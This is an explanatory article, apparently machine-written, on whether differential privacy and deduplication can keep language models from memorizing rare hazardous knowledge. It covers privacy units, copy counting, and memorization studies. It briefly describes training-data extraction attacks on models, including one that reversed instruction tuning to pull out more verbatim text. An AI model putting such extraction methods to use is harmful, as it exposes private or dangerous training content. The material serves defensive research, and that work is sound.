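# Differential privacy as a limit on memorized dangerous knowledge in trained models

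## Memorization, hazardous knowledge and differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one record from a dataset changes the probability of any result of a computation by no more than a stated amount. Cynthia Dwork and other computer scientists devised it in 2006 for statistical databases, so that researchers could learn from medical records, for example, without exposing any patient. Engineers have since applied it to training neural networks, where the records are pieces of training data and the result is the trained model.

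The DP guarantee also appeals to people who worry about hazardous knowledge rather than privacy. Hazardous knowledge is information that would materially help someone cause serious harm, whether one rare detail or a whole field of technique, and some of the text that language models train on contains it. If DP keeps a model from retaining a stranger's phone number, it might also keep the model from retaining a dangerous recipe. Whether it does depends on the form in which the model holds the information.

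### What a language model retains

A language model is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. It takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each possible next token. Tokens, as Smith, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks Stemming from Language Models*, define them, are small meaningful units of text: words, parts of words or single characters. During training, a program draws a batch of passages and computes a loss for each one, which is high when the model gave low probability to the tokens that actually came next. It then works out the gradient, the direction in which the parameters would have to move to raise the loss fastest, and moves them a short way in the opposite direction:

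$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \nabla_{\theta} L(x_j, \theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $x_1, \dots, x_m$ for the passages in the batch, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the size of the step. Each passage contributes one term to the sum. (DP-SGD, the standard private training algorithm, intervenes at exactly this point, by limiting the size of each term and adding random noise to the total.)

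The training loss does not distinguish between learning English and learning somebody's address. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) observe in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that the "optimal" solution to the training task is to memorize which token follows every prefix in the training set. Real models memorize far less than that, but they still retain a good deal, in at least three forms.

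One form of memorization is verbatim, where the model is given the right opening and produces the exact continuation from its training data. Carlini and his co-authors found that GPT-2, a model OpenAI trained on web pages, could reproduce a random 128-bit identifier that occurred in only one training document. Nobody can guess such a string or derive it from general knowledge, so the model must have got it from the data. GPT-2 could also reproduce the MIT software licence, which is less interesting because the licence occurs thousands of times on the web.

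Memorization is harder to detect when a model can express a fact in different words. When the same researchers prompted GPT-2 with a street address in San Francisco, it supplied 94107, a correct zip code for the city. The model need not have copied that line from anywhere. It retained a link between a city and a number, which a user can retrieve with many differently worded questions. Tests for exact copying will miss this. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a looser standard, approximate memorization, which counts an output as memorized if it is only a few edits away from the training text. That catches light paraphrase, but a fact restated in a new sentence may share almost no words with its source. Rewording also makes it harder to clean the data beforehand because, as Smith and colleagues note, free text can hold much the same private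 information in various formats.

Some abilities are assembled from many sources. A model that can find the error in a new computer program learned to do this from many programs and discussions of programs, none of which need contain that error. It would still have the ability if any one of them were removed from the training data. It would be odd to call this memorization if the word means retaining specific training content, as shown when a model reproduces that content or rates it far likelier than a model trained without it would. A verbatim string fits that definition, and so does a fact the model learned from a few identifiable passages.

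The line between useful generalization and memorization is not sharp, and Xiong and colleagues list it among the field's open questions. Here, the number of sources that contain a piece of knowledge matters more than which category it falls into. A fact repeated on ten thousand pages is about as robust as an ability, while a procedure that appears in a single manual is nearly as fragile as a random string.

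### The definition

Call two datasets neighbouring if they are identical except that one of them contains one additional record. Let $M$ be a training algorithm that makes some random choices along the way. $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets $D$ and $D'$, taken in either order, and for every set $S$ of possible outcomes,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

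The presence or absence of a single record can multiply the probability of any result by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus a small additional amount $\delta$. The probabilities come from the algorithm's random choices, with the data held fixed. An outcome is an entire trained model, and $S$ can be any collection of models, such as all those from which a certain test would recover a certain string. The inequality has to hold for every possible extra record and every such collection, including those that correspond to attacks nobody has yet invented.

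The privacy budget consists of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, and smaller values mean a stronger guarantee. At $\varepsilon = 2$, an outcome's probability can rise to at most $e^2 \approx 7.39$ times its original value, plus $\delta$.

Google used that value to train VaultGemma, which Sinha and McKenna (2025) presented in September 2025 as the most capable model yet trained from scratch with DP. Google DeepMind's *VaultGemma* page gives the guarantee for each training sequence as $\varepsilon \le 2.0$ and $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$. If training without a particular sequence would give a one-in-a-million chance of a model that reveals some string, training with it gives a chance of at most 7.4 in a million, plus roughly one in ten billion.

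The same budget gives much weaker protection against outcomes that were likely anyway. If the chance without the sequence was one half, multiplying by 7.4 gives a bound above 1, which is no limit. Applying the inequality to the opposite outcome, with the two datasets swapped, gives a tighter bound, but it is still about 93 percent. So $\varepsilon = 2$ is strong protection for a long random string, which no model would produce by luck, but rather weak protection for anything that a model trained without the record might well have produced.

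*Our Data, Ourselves* (Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues, 2006) added $\delta$ to the original definition to relax it for events that are not especially likely. An example from *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues) shows why $\delta$ should be far below $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of rows in the database. A procedure that picks one row at random and publishes it in full would satisfy the inequality with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 1/n$, because changing one person's row alters the distribution of the output by only $1/n$, yet it exposes someone every time it runs.

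The definition does not specify what counts as a record. Whoever trains the model has to choose this privacy unit, which could be a short sequence of tokens, a document or everything by one author.

### Where the concern came from

DP predates every major language model. In 1977 Dalenius proposed that a statistical database should reveal nothing about an individual that one could not learn without it. Dwork's *Differential Privacy* (2006) proved that a formal version of this goal is unattainable and, in a variant of the result, that a database can compromise the privacy of even people who are not in it. Instead, she proposed measuring the additional risk a person runs by taking part. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, also from 2006, stated the definition under the name "ε-indistinguishability" and gave a simple way to meet it.

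Memorization in language models became a research subject in its own right about a decade later. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added one sentence containing a social security number to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small network on the text. The network had some 600,000 parameters, too few to store the whole text, and the researchers took care to avoid overtraining, the point at which a model starts to get worse on text outside its training set. When they typed the start of the sentence and the first few digits, the network still filled in the rest of the number.

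They turned this into a method of measurement. A canary is an artificial text, such as "The random number is" followed by nine random digits, which a researcher inserts into the training data on purpose. After training, one ranks the canary by likelihood against all the other numbers that might have stood in its place. Its exposure is

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2(\text{number of candidates}) - \log_2(\text{rank})$$

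With a billion candidates, a canary ranked first has an exposure of about 30. Each additional point of exposure halves the number of guesses an attacker needs. Ordinary training gave an estimated exposure of 31.0, and the researchers could extract the canary. Two standard remedies for overtraining, weight decay and dropout, made no significant difference, and neither did storing the parameters at lower precision. With differentially private training, exposure stayed below 4 in every run.

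This was encouraging, but it is weaker evidence for the guarantee than it looks. Exposure stayed just as low at $\varepsilon = 10^9$, where the inequality permits practically anything. In those runs the protection came from what the algorithm did to the gradients, and the formal bound had nothing to do with it. (The method itself has lasted: *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) still measures memorization with canaries and exposure.)

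A 2020 study of GPT-2, published at a conference the following year, extended the research from secrets planted in small networks to real ones in a large model. The largest version of GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text. The researchers generated 600,000 samples, used several statistical signals to pick out the suspicious ones, and checked 1,800 by hand and against the training data. They confirmed that 604 were memorized, including names, phone numbers and an online conversation between six users. From one snippet of code, they could extract the whole 1,450-line file. Many people had assumed that GPT-2 could not be memorizing much because it showed little sign of overtraining.

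The paper's most quoted finding is that a model can memorize content from *just one* document, but one document can contain many copies of the same content. In the nine examples of random strings for which the researchers report counts, each string appeared between 10 and 311 times in a single document. In a test of web links listed on one page, the largest model reproduced every tested link that occurred at least 33 times and none that occurred 17 times or fewer.

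### Why someone worried about hazards might want it

The secrets in this early work were card numbers and contact details, and none of the work concerned weapons or pathogens. But a rare dangerous detail resembles those secrets in some respects. It may appear in very few places and be impossible to reconstruct from general knowledge, and once a model has memorized it, a user who finds the right prompt can extract it.

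Other defences against memorization of hazardous text all have gaps. A filter can remove only the text it detects, and Carlini and colleagues did not consider blacklists an effective defence even for something as regular as a card number, because formats and typing errors vary too much. Differential privacy applies to every record, including those nobody thought to look for, so it requires no list of dangerous content.

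A failed attempt to extract memorized text from the finished model may only mean that the tester used the wrong prompt. GPT-2 gave 25 correct digits of pi when prompted with "3.14159" and 799 when prompted with "pi is 3.14159". DP limits what any prompt could achieve. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) explains that nearly all standard DP methods hold against adversaries with unlimited computing power and any amount of outside information.

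Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not remove the text it has memorized. Xiong and colleagues describe a 2023 attack that pushed instruction-tuned models back towards their earlier behaviour and extracted up to 150 times more verbatim training text than ordinary queries did. Differential privacy constrains the training process, so its guarantee covers the parameters themselves and would still hold after someone had removed the refusals. It would also reduce the need to attempt machine unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been used.

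### Records and content

Differential privacy (DP) protects individual records, but knowledge is hazardous because of its content. Dwork's standard example of what DP is for shows this gap clearly.

In an example from Dwork (2011), *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer who reads it raises the premiums of Mary, a smoker. Dwork argues that the study has not violated Mary's privacy, because her premiums rise whether or not her own data were in it. The same finding may also help her by persuading her to quit smoking. DP guarantees that her decision to take part makes almost no difference to what happens to her, but it deliberately allows everyone to learn that smoking causes cancer. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* makes the same argument about a 40-year-old Mr. S, in a dispute over the use of DP in the US census.

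Suppose the study publishes the number of smokers who developed cancer. Adding or removing one patient changes that count by at most 1. The 2006 paper's method adds random noise from the Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve, with a spread of $1/\varepsilon$. This is just enough noise to keep the probability of any published figure within a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ when one patient is added or removed. At $\varepsilon = 2$, the noise averages 0.5 in size, so a true count of 900 might be published as 899.6. The noise obscures any one patient's contribution but has no noticeable effect on the conclusion, which rests on hundreds of patients.

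If four hundred web pages describe a dangerous technique, the pages correspond to the patients in the smoking study and the technique corresponds to the finding. DP ensures that no single page makes much difference to the trained model, but it does not prevent the model from learning the technique, just as it did not prevent the public from learning about smoking. If the training algorithm is good, the model probably will learn it, because designers of private algorithms aim to capture what many records have in common while masking what is peculiar to each. This appeals to medical researchers, but for someone trying to limit hazardous knowledge, the general finding is the harm, and it hardly matters which pages it came from.

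DP's guarantee for a single record implies a weaker one for several records taken together, known as group privacy, but it deteriorates quickly as the group grows. Private training also tends to keep models from capturing the rare material that Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues call the "long tails" of the data. They count this as a drawback, and for most purposes it is, but it is the desired effect when the rare material is dangerous. However, the noise affects all rare content alike, so a model may fail to learn an obscure treatment along with an obscure poison.

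The case for DP as a limit on hazardous knowledge is therefore strongest when only one record contains the knowledge, and it weakens with each additional record that contains it. Those records are also hard to count. The GPT-2 researchers considered a guarantee for each web page but noticed that even a rare snippet, such as one person's contact details, might appear on more than one page. They concluded that it was unclear how to apply DP to web data "in a principled and effective way".

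## Specifying the knowledge to be limited and the unit to be protected

A developer who wants to apply differential privacy to web data has to decide what the model must not retain and what counts as one record. These decisions depend on each other. The guarantee cannot apply directly to a policy such as "nothing about explosives", even if the policy is sensible, because no record corresponds to it. A single secret number is much easier to protect if the developer knows where it appears.

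Suppose a training set contains three items that someone wants to keep out of a model. Item A is a random 12-digit code that appears in one training sequence. Item B is another such code, which appears in ten sequences. Item C is a textbook method explained in 20,000 documents, such as the usual way of solving quadratic equations.

All three are harmless. The codes stand for any detail that nobody can guess, such as an exact setting that took someone years to find. There are a trillion possible 12-digit codes, so a model that never saw A or B would output the right one with a probability of about $10^{-12}$. Item C has no such baseline, because a capable model might work out the method from the other mathematics it learned, even if it had seen none of the 20,000 explanations.

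### What counts as one record

The guarantee applies at full strength only to an item contained in a single record. Whether item B meets this condition depends on the privacy unit and on where the ten sequences came from. They could be parts of one long document, or posts by ten strangers on ten websites. The table gives the number of records that contain any part of each item, assuming every digit is a separate token.

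| Privacy unit | Item A | Item B in one long document | Item B from ten strangers | Item C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 12 | 120 | 120 | millions |
| Sequence | 1 | 10 | 10 | roughly 20,000 |
| Document | 1 | 1 | 10 | 20,000 |
| Author | 1 | 1 | 10 | somewhat fewer |
| Source (such as a website) | 1 | 1 | 10 | fewer still |

A single token is too small a unit to protect even item A. *DP-Forward* (2023) defines a version of DP in which neighbouring sequences differ in one token, which makes sense when a single "yes" or "no" is the sensitive part. Hiding item A means hiding twelve tokens, and the basic rule for groups multiplies $\varepsilon$ by the number of records. At $\varepsilon = 2$ per token, with $\delta = 0$ for simplicity, the code's probability could rise by a factor of $e^{24}$, or about 26 billion, from one in a trillion to about 1 in 38. The real model might leak far less,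 but the guarantee rules out little. *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (2025), which deals with privatizing text word by word, also calls the one-word unit limiting, and combines the words' privacy budgets into one for the whole document.

Sequences are a convenient unit because the training program processes text in sequences (1,024 tokens long for VaultGemma). But they have little to do with meaning, and the developer chooses their length. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) points out that the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ offer substantially different privacy at 32 tokens and at 128. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, give the example of Wikipedia, where a record could be an article or a paragraph. Paragraphs are easier to protect because splitting the articles makes the dataset look larger, but the guarantee is weaker. A developer can therefore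 report a lower $\varepsilon$ by shortening the record. Ponomareva and her co-authors consider comparisons between results for different units of text largely meaningless.

A document is a more intuitive unit. It covers a manual that repeats item B on ten pages, but not a second manual that copied it. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) uses whole documents as the unit in its fine-tuning experiments on Wikipedia, to represent settings where each document corresponds to a different person.

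However, people often write more than one document. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017) therefore took a user's entire history as the unit, since someone may type the same sensitive phrase several times. By contrast, *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025) assumes that each individual contributes a single sequence. That is far from true of the Enron Corporation's emails, which Chua, Huang and colleagues sorted by sender in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024). The median sender had 2 records and the average was 13.2, but one sender had 5,049. If that person mentioned the same fact in every email, a guarantee for each record would give the fact practically no protection. A developer can deal with this by capping the number of records per author and applying the group rule, or by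 having the algorithm limit each author's average gradient instead of each record's.

Even then, other people may write about you. *It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Alice emailing Bob to say she hopes he is recovering well from surgery. If the email counts only as Alice's, protecting everything Bob wrote does not protect the news of his surgery. Ganesh and colleagues attribute each message to its sender and all its recipients, then train on a subset of messages in which each person appears only a limited number of times. (Finding the largest such subset is NP-hard, so they use a greedy method.) This works for email because the headers list everyone involved. A web page may not even name its author, and it does not list the people who copied from it.

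The source is the largest of these units. Ponomareva and colleagues discuss a dataset from several hospitals, each of which wants protection for all its patients as a group. But fine-tuning a language model with DP typically takes at least tens of thousands of units, and few datasets include that many hospitals. There are enough websites, but if each one is a record, the algorithm has to limit a whole encyclopedia's influence as tightly as a personal blog's. A copy of item B on a mirror site would still be a separate record.

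### Secrets without boundaries

Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, doubt that any of these units is the right one. In their main example, Alice texts Bob that she is getting a divorce. Bob asks about custody of her children, and later tells Charlie the news. Deleting everything Alice wrote would leave Bob's messages, and deleting the whole conversation between Alice and Bob would still leave the one between Bob and Charlie, in which Alice took no part. It is also unclear which messages reveal the secret. A reader could infer the divorce from Bob's question about custody, and perhaps from a later message that refers to Alice as single.

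Brown and her co-authors argue that protection should not weaken as more people share a secret, because there is no number $k$ such that information shared with $k$ people can be presumed harmless. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about shell companies, for over a year before they published their findings, and the number of people who knew the information did not make it less sensitive. Deduplication would not help, because the journalists' emails covered the same subject but were not copies of each other.

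Brown and colleagues would ideally like "secret-level" DP, under which adding or removing a secret, wherever it occurs, would hardly affect the model. But this requires knowing where each secret begins and ends, and much of DP's appeal is that nobody has to know that. *User-Entity Differential Privacy in Learning Natural Language Models* (2022) takes a step toward secret-level DP by trying to protect both users and sensitive entities in the text, since a user-level guarantee does not cover the entities.

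Ponomareva and colleagues agree that secret-level DP is unrealistic at present, but they are more optimistic about ordinary DP. If relatives discuss one person's illness and it appears in five users' data, group privacy still gives some protection. Someone with two accounts might see their effective $\varepsilon$ go from 1 to 2, which is worse but far from infinite. This seems right for small groups, but it does not help the 300 journalists. Brown and colleagues accept that actual leakage is often smaller than the provable bound and that training with DP is better than training without it. They mainly dispute whether anyone should call the result a guarantee of privacy.

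### How far this applies to hazards

Part of the argument also applies to hazardous knowledge, and the part about boundaries may be even stronger there. Alice's divorce is a single fact, but a dangerous procedure can consist of individually harmless steps that different people explain in different places. No single document, author or website then contains the hazard, so no choice of unit solves the problem.

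Context matters less for identifying dangerous knowledge than for identifying private information. Whether a message violates Alice's privacy depends on who is telling whom, which the text often does not show. An exact quantity in a recipe for poison is dangerous regardless of who wrote it down. (Who asks the model for that quantity affects whether the model should answer, but it does not change the training record.) Experts can therefore list at least some hazards in advance, whereas nobody could list the secrets of millions of people.

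The claim that there is no safe $k$ also seems weaker for hazards. The Panama Papers stayed secret because 300 people kept quiet. But if 20,000 public web pages explain a technique, anyone with a search engine can find it, and a model that repeats it adds less danger than one that reveals something like item A. The model may still add some danger, for instance by answering the questions of a person who could not follow the textbook. But the more copies there are, the less the model's knowledge tends to matter, so it is more reasonable here for protection to weaken as the number of copies grows. Item B is still a problem, because ten copies are few enough that most people would never find the code by themselves, but enough to weaken a sequence-level guarantee badly.

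Since experts can list some hazards, a developer could in principle define the unit around them, treating all the sequences that contain item B as one record. This would be formally valid, but anyone who can find all ten sequences can also delete them, which is easier and removes the code entirely. A unit based on content therefore only works for hazards that the developer could delete instead. DP is most useful for hazards that people cannot find, and for these the developer has to choose a unit without knowing how the hazard is spread across the data. This favours documents or websites over sequences, if the developer can accept the extra noise.

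### Counting copies

The value of a guarantee for item B depends heavily on whether there are really ten copies, and undercounting them is the dangerous mistake. At $\varepsilon = 2$, again with $\delta = 0$, someone who finds only five of the ten would understate the permitted increase in probability by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Deleting the copies that are found helps, but the limit then depends on how many were missed.

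The simplest method is to search for the exact string. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a compressed index of 46 terabytes of internet text that returns the count for a short string in less than half a second. An exact search would find item A if someone had typed it as 12 consecutive digits, even on a near-duplicate page with different surrounding text. It would miss item A if someone had added hyphens or spelled out the digits. Brown and colleagues give the example of a social security number written out in words, beginning "the first 2 digits are two two".

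String search does worse with things that have several names. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Buffalo Bills, an American football team that appears in many passages as "the Bills" or just "the team". Adding nicknames to the search brings in irrelevant text, such as passages about the city of Buffalo. In the paper's tests, the precision of string search fell as low as 27 percent, while the *LMEnt* method stayed above 97 percent. That method labels every mention of an entity in English Wikipedia, partly with software that links phrases like "the team" to what they refer to. This software found 310 million of the 400 million mentions, though other methods also found some of these. Labelling 3.6 billion tokens took five days on eight GPUs. At that rate, labelling the 13 trillion tokens in VaultGemma's source dataset would take about fifty years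 on the same GPUs.

It takes less work to count documents that mention two related entities. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took trivia questions, such as where Dante was born, and used software to match names in the training data to entries in a knowledge base. They then counted the documents that mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer, in this case Dante and Florence. Models answered more accurately when the count was higher. The 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM answered about 25 percent of questions correctly with around ten relevant documents, and over 55 percent with 10,000. To check that the documents were the cause, the researchers retrained a smaller model without some of these documents, and its accuracy fell most on the questions that had lost many of them.

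These counts are rough, however. When Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of 300 documents, 33 percent contained enough to answer the question, another 27 percent contained something relevant, and 40 percent were of no use. The method also misses documents. It sometimes found none for a question, and the researchers discarded those cases as probable software errors. They also searched only the English part of BLOOM's multilingual training data. Counting this way also does not suit a 12-digit code, which has no entry in a knowledge base, or a method like item C, which is not a link between two names.

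For item C, the practical option is a topic classifier, a model that scores how likely each document is to concern a given subject. Developers also use classifiers to filter out hazardous text. An algebra classifier would find the textbooks, but it could easily miss an answer on a physics forum that solves a quadratic equation in passing. It would also count algebra pages that never explain the method, so the total could be too low or too high. Brown and colleagues give further reasons why classifiers miss sensitive text. Someone has to define the categories in advance, people invent new words to get around automated moderation, and sometimes nothing in the text itself shows that it is sensitive, as with Bob's question about custody.

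The version of the data one searches also matters, because developers often sample good documents more than once when they assemble the final training set. *VaultGemma: A Differentially Private Gemma Model* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) reports that a single document could enter VaultGemma's training set up to seven times, with each repeated sequence counting as a separate record. Someone who found item A once in the original documents could therefore be relying on a single-record guarantee for a code that was in seven records.

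## Removing duplicates from the training data

Many passages appear repeatedly on the web, so training data can contain duplicates even if a developer samples each page only once. Sites share licences, adverts and news agency reports, and some generate thousands of pages from one template. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found a garbled 61-word sentence about wedding design 61,036 times in C4, a 350-gigabyte collection of web text whose creators had already tried to remove repeated paragraphs.

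Deduplication removes repeated or nearly repeated text. Developers do it largely to save computing time, and it seems to do little harm to model performance. Lee and colleagues found that models trained on deduplicated C4 predicted text from other sources about as well as models trained on the original C4, and sometimes better. Deduplication can also reduce the number of records containing a dangerous detail without anyone having to recognize the detail as dangerous. How well this works depends on how the program decides whether two texts are duplicates.

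### Finding the duplicates

The method that needs the least computation creates a short fingerprint, called a hash, for each document and deletes any document whose hash matches an earlier one. Changing a single character changes the hash, so this removes only exact copies. RealNews, a collection of news articles, had been deduplicated by comparing hashes of each article's first 100 characters, but Lee and colleagues still classed 13.6 percent of its articles as near-duplicates. In another news dataset, they found two copies of one report that differed only at the start, where one had "MINEOLA, N.Y." and the other "(AP)".

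Exact substring removal finds passages that occur in more than one document, even if the rest of each document is different. The program joins all the documents into one long string, takes every suffix (the text from some position to the end), and sorts the suffixes alphabetically. For "banana" the order is "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na", "nana". The list of their starting positions (6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3) is the suffix array. Sorting puts repeated text side by side. The two suffixes that begin with "ana", for example, are neighbours. The program therefore only has to compare each suffix with the next one, instead of comparing every passage with every other. Where two neighbours begin with the same 50 or more tokens, it deletes the shared passage from one of the documents.

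Lee and colleagues set the threshold at 50 tokens. Matches of fewer than ten tokens are very common because people reuse ordinary phrases. The researchers inspected matches of 25 tokens, found no accidental ones, and doubled that length to be cautious. Building the suffix array for C4 took under 12 hours on a single 96-core machine, and removing the duplicates took less than another hour. The procedure removed 7.2 percent of the tokens. Its main inconvenience is storage, since the array occupies 1.5 terabytes.

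Exact matching works badly on pages generated from a template. C4 contains two nearly identical adverts, one for flights from Halifax to Basel and one for flights from Maui to Dubrovnik. Different place names and dates interrupt the shared text every few words, so no matching run reaches 50 tokens.

MinHash, an algorithm from 1997, handles such cases by comparing whole documents. It treats a document as the set of all five-word runs that occur in it. The similarity of two documents, known as the Jaccard index, is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in the two together:

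$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

C4 has 360 million documents, and so about $6 \times 10^{16}$ pairs, which is too many to check. MinHash avoids this by applying a hash function to every run in a document and keeping only the smallest result. The chance that two documents have the same smallest result is equal to their Jaccard index. Lee and colleagues repeated this with 9,000 hash functions, divided into 450 groups of 20, and treated a pair as a possible match if all 20 results agreed in at least one group. For two documents with similarity $s$, the probability of this is

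$$1 - (1 - s^{20})^{450}$$

The chance that the program picks out a pair of documents as possible duplicates is 99.5 percent at a similarity of 0.8, about 30 percent at 0.7, and 0.04 percent at 0.5. The program then compares the candidate pairs word by word and confirms those that are more than 80 percent alike. Running this on C4 used about 41.5 kilowatt-hours, less than 1 percent of the energy the researchers needed to train one 1.5-billion-parameter model on the data. The program classed 3 percent of the documents as near-duplicates. Most clusters of near-duplicates contained two pages, but the largest contained 250,933.

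MinHash has the opposite weakness to exact matching. If two long articles share only one paragraph, their overall similarity is low, so both copies of the paragraph stay in the dataset. Developers can run both methods, though the two overlap considerably. In C4, 77 percent of the documents that MinHash removed also contained an exact 50-token match.

Neither method detects reworded duplicates. Embedding-based removal, or semantic deduplication, is meant to find them. A pretrained model converts each document into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program then removes documents whose embeddings are closer together than a chosen threshold, as Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) describe in *Mosaic Memory*.

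This requires running a model over the entire dataset, but that may be affordable. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, put the cost of training at about six operations per parameter for each token, and the cost of running a model without training it at about a third of that. By this reckoning, a 100-million-parameter embedding model could process C4 for about 1 percent of the computation that Lee and colleagues used to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on it for two passes. (Comparing the embeddings costs extra.)

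Choosing the threshold is harder. If it is too strict, the program misses heavily reworded copies. If it is too loose, the program deletes different pages about the same subject, which a developer usually wants to keep. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) called detecting text with the same meaning in different words a challenging open problem, and they studied only exact copies.

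### How much memorization falls

Lee and colleagues trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on the original C4 dataset and others on versions deduplicated by exact matching and by MinHash. They had each model generate 100,000 texts without a prompt, then measured the share of tokens that were part of a run of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data. After one pass through the data, that share was 1.9 percent for the model trained on the original dataset, 0.19 percent with MinHash and 0.14 percent with exact matching.

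Kandpal and colleagues found a reason why removing only a few percent of the data could produce a tenfold drop. They generated large amounts of text from models with between 117 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and compared how often each training passage appeared in the output with how many copies of it were in the training data. A model that drew passages at random from its training data would produce a passage with ten copies ten times as often as a passage with one. The real models produced it about 1,000 times as often. This is roughly consistent with a rate that grows with the cube of the number of copies, in which case halving the copies would make a passage appear one-eighth as often in the output.

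To test deduplication directly, Kandpal and colleagues generated a million samples from each of two models. The model trained on ordinary C4 reproduced 1,427,212 different 400-character passages from its training data, and the model trained on deduplicated C4 reproduced 68,090, about a twentieth as many. However, both models came from Lee and colleagues, so the two papers are not independent evidence about how well deduplication works. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, from 2022, also used this family of models.

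The remaining 68,090 passages also matter. Lee and colleagues prompted their models with the first 32 tokens of passages from the training data. For passages with duplicates, the original model closely matched the true continuation over 40 percent of the time. The models trained on deduplicated data did so less often, but still more often for passages that had once had duplicates than for unique ones, evidently because some copies had survived. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) suggests that copies survive because any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes has to be imperfect, and because reasonable definitions of a duplicate differ, so a program that follows one definition leaves behind duplicates under another.

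Results from the Pythia models are less encouraging. These models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and their developers trained each size twice, once on a public dataset called the Pile and once on a deduplicated copy. Biderman and colleagues gave the models the first 32 tokens of training sequences and counted a sequence as memorized if a model reproduced the next 32 tokens exactly. The 12-billion-parameter model had memorized 1.62 percent of the sequences. The models trained on the deduplicated copy memorized only slightly less.

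Biderman and colleagues suggest this may be because the deduplicated models went through their data one and a half times, which in effect put some of the duplicates back. That is plausible because Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the number of passes roughly tripled the rate of copying. But Lee and colleagues' deduplicated models also made a second pass, and their copying rose only from 0.14 to 0.17 percent with exact matching and from 0.19 to 0.26 percent with MinHash, so the extra half pass probably does not account for the whole difference. The Pythia test was also more demanding, because it gave the model the true opening of each passage instead of waiting for it to copy spontaneously. Someone trying to extract a particular secret may well know the words that come before it.

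Biderman and colleagues also point out that studies of deduplication measure average memorization, and that nobody can rely on deduplication to keep a model from memorizing a specific passage. This matters more for hazards than for most other purposes. A developer who wants to avoid copyright complaints would welcome a twentyfold reduction in memorization, but if the training data contains one very dangerous detail, the risk depends on whether the model still memorizes that detail.

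### Inserting a known number of copies

All these comparisons rely on duplicates that happened to be in the data. Text that occurs thousands of times tends to differ from rarer text in other ways. Licences and adverts are formulaic, for example, so a model might reproduce them partly because they are easy to predict. To isolate the effect of repetition, researchers have to choose which texts to repeat.

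Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, did this on a larger scale than earlier controlled studies. They trained eight main models, one for each combination of model size (1 billion or 8 billion parameters), amount of training text (100 billion or 500 billion tokens) and version of that text. The standard version was ordinary web text that others had already deduplicated. In the other version, the researchers inserted passages from books and Wikipedia, invented biographies, court cases, chat logs and exam questions. They randomly assigned each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, though a few of the smaller sets used fewer of these levels. To keep the counts accurate, they first deleted 7,540 documents that matched the inserted texts. The insertions made up 0.08 percent of the smaller corpus and 0.016 percent of the larger one, and did not noticeably change the models' general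 abilities.

More copies led to more memorization, but the number needed to see an effect depended on the test. With the 8-billion-parameter model and the smaller corpus, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably raised the probability the model assigned to it. Differences in verbatim reproduction appeared only at 16 copies. For some sets of exam questions, a single copy raised the model's accuracy. A developer can be sure that an inserted text had no influence only if the training data contains no copies of it.

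The biographies are the closest thing in the study to hazardous details. Each was a short text about an invented person, with nine attributes such as a birthplace, an email address and a long random identifier. When the researchers supplied most of a biography and asked for a missing attribute, the same 8-billion-parameter model was right almost every time after training on just 16 copies, but it was right much less often when they supplied only the name. Success varied by attribute, so a model could retain one fact from a document but not another. The researchers describe their tests as giving a lower bound on memorization, since a better prompt might have extracted more.

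Models trained on 500 billion tokens also memorized less than models trained on 100 billion on nearly every task, with the same texts inserted the same number of times. Memorization seems to depend on a text's frequency relative to the rest of the corpus, as well as on the number of copies. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend diluting sensitive data in a larger corpus, in addition to removing duplicates.

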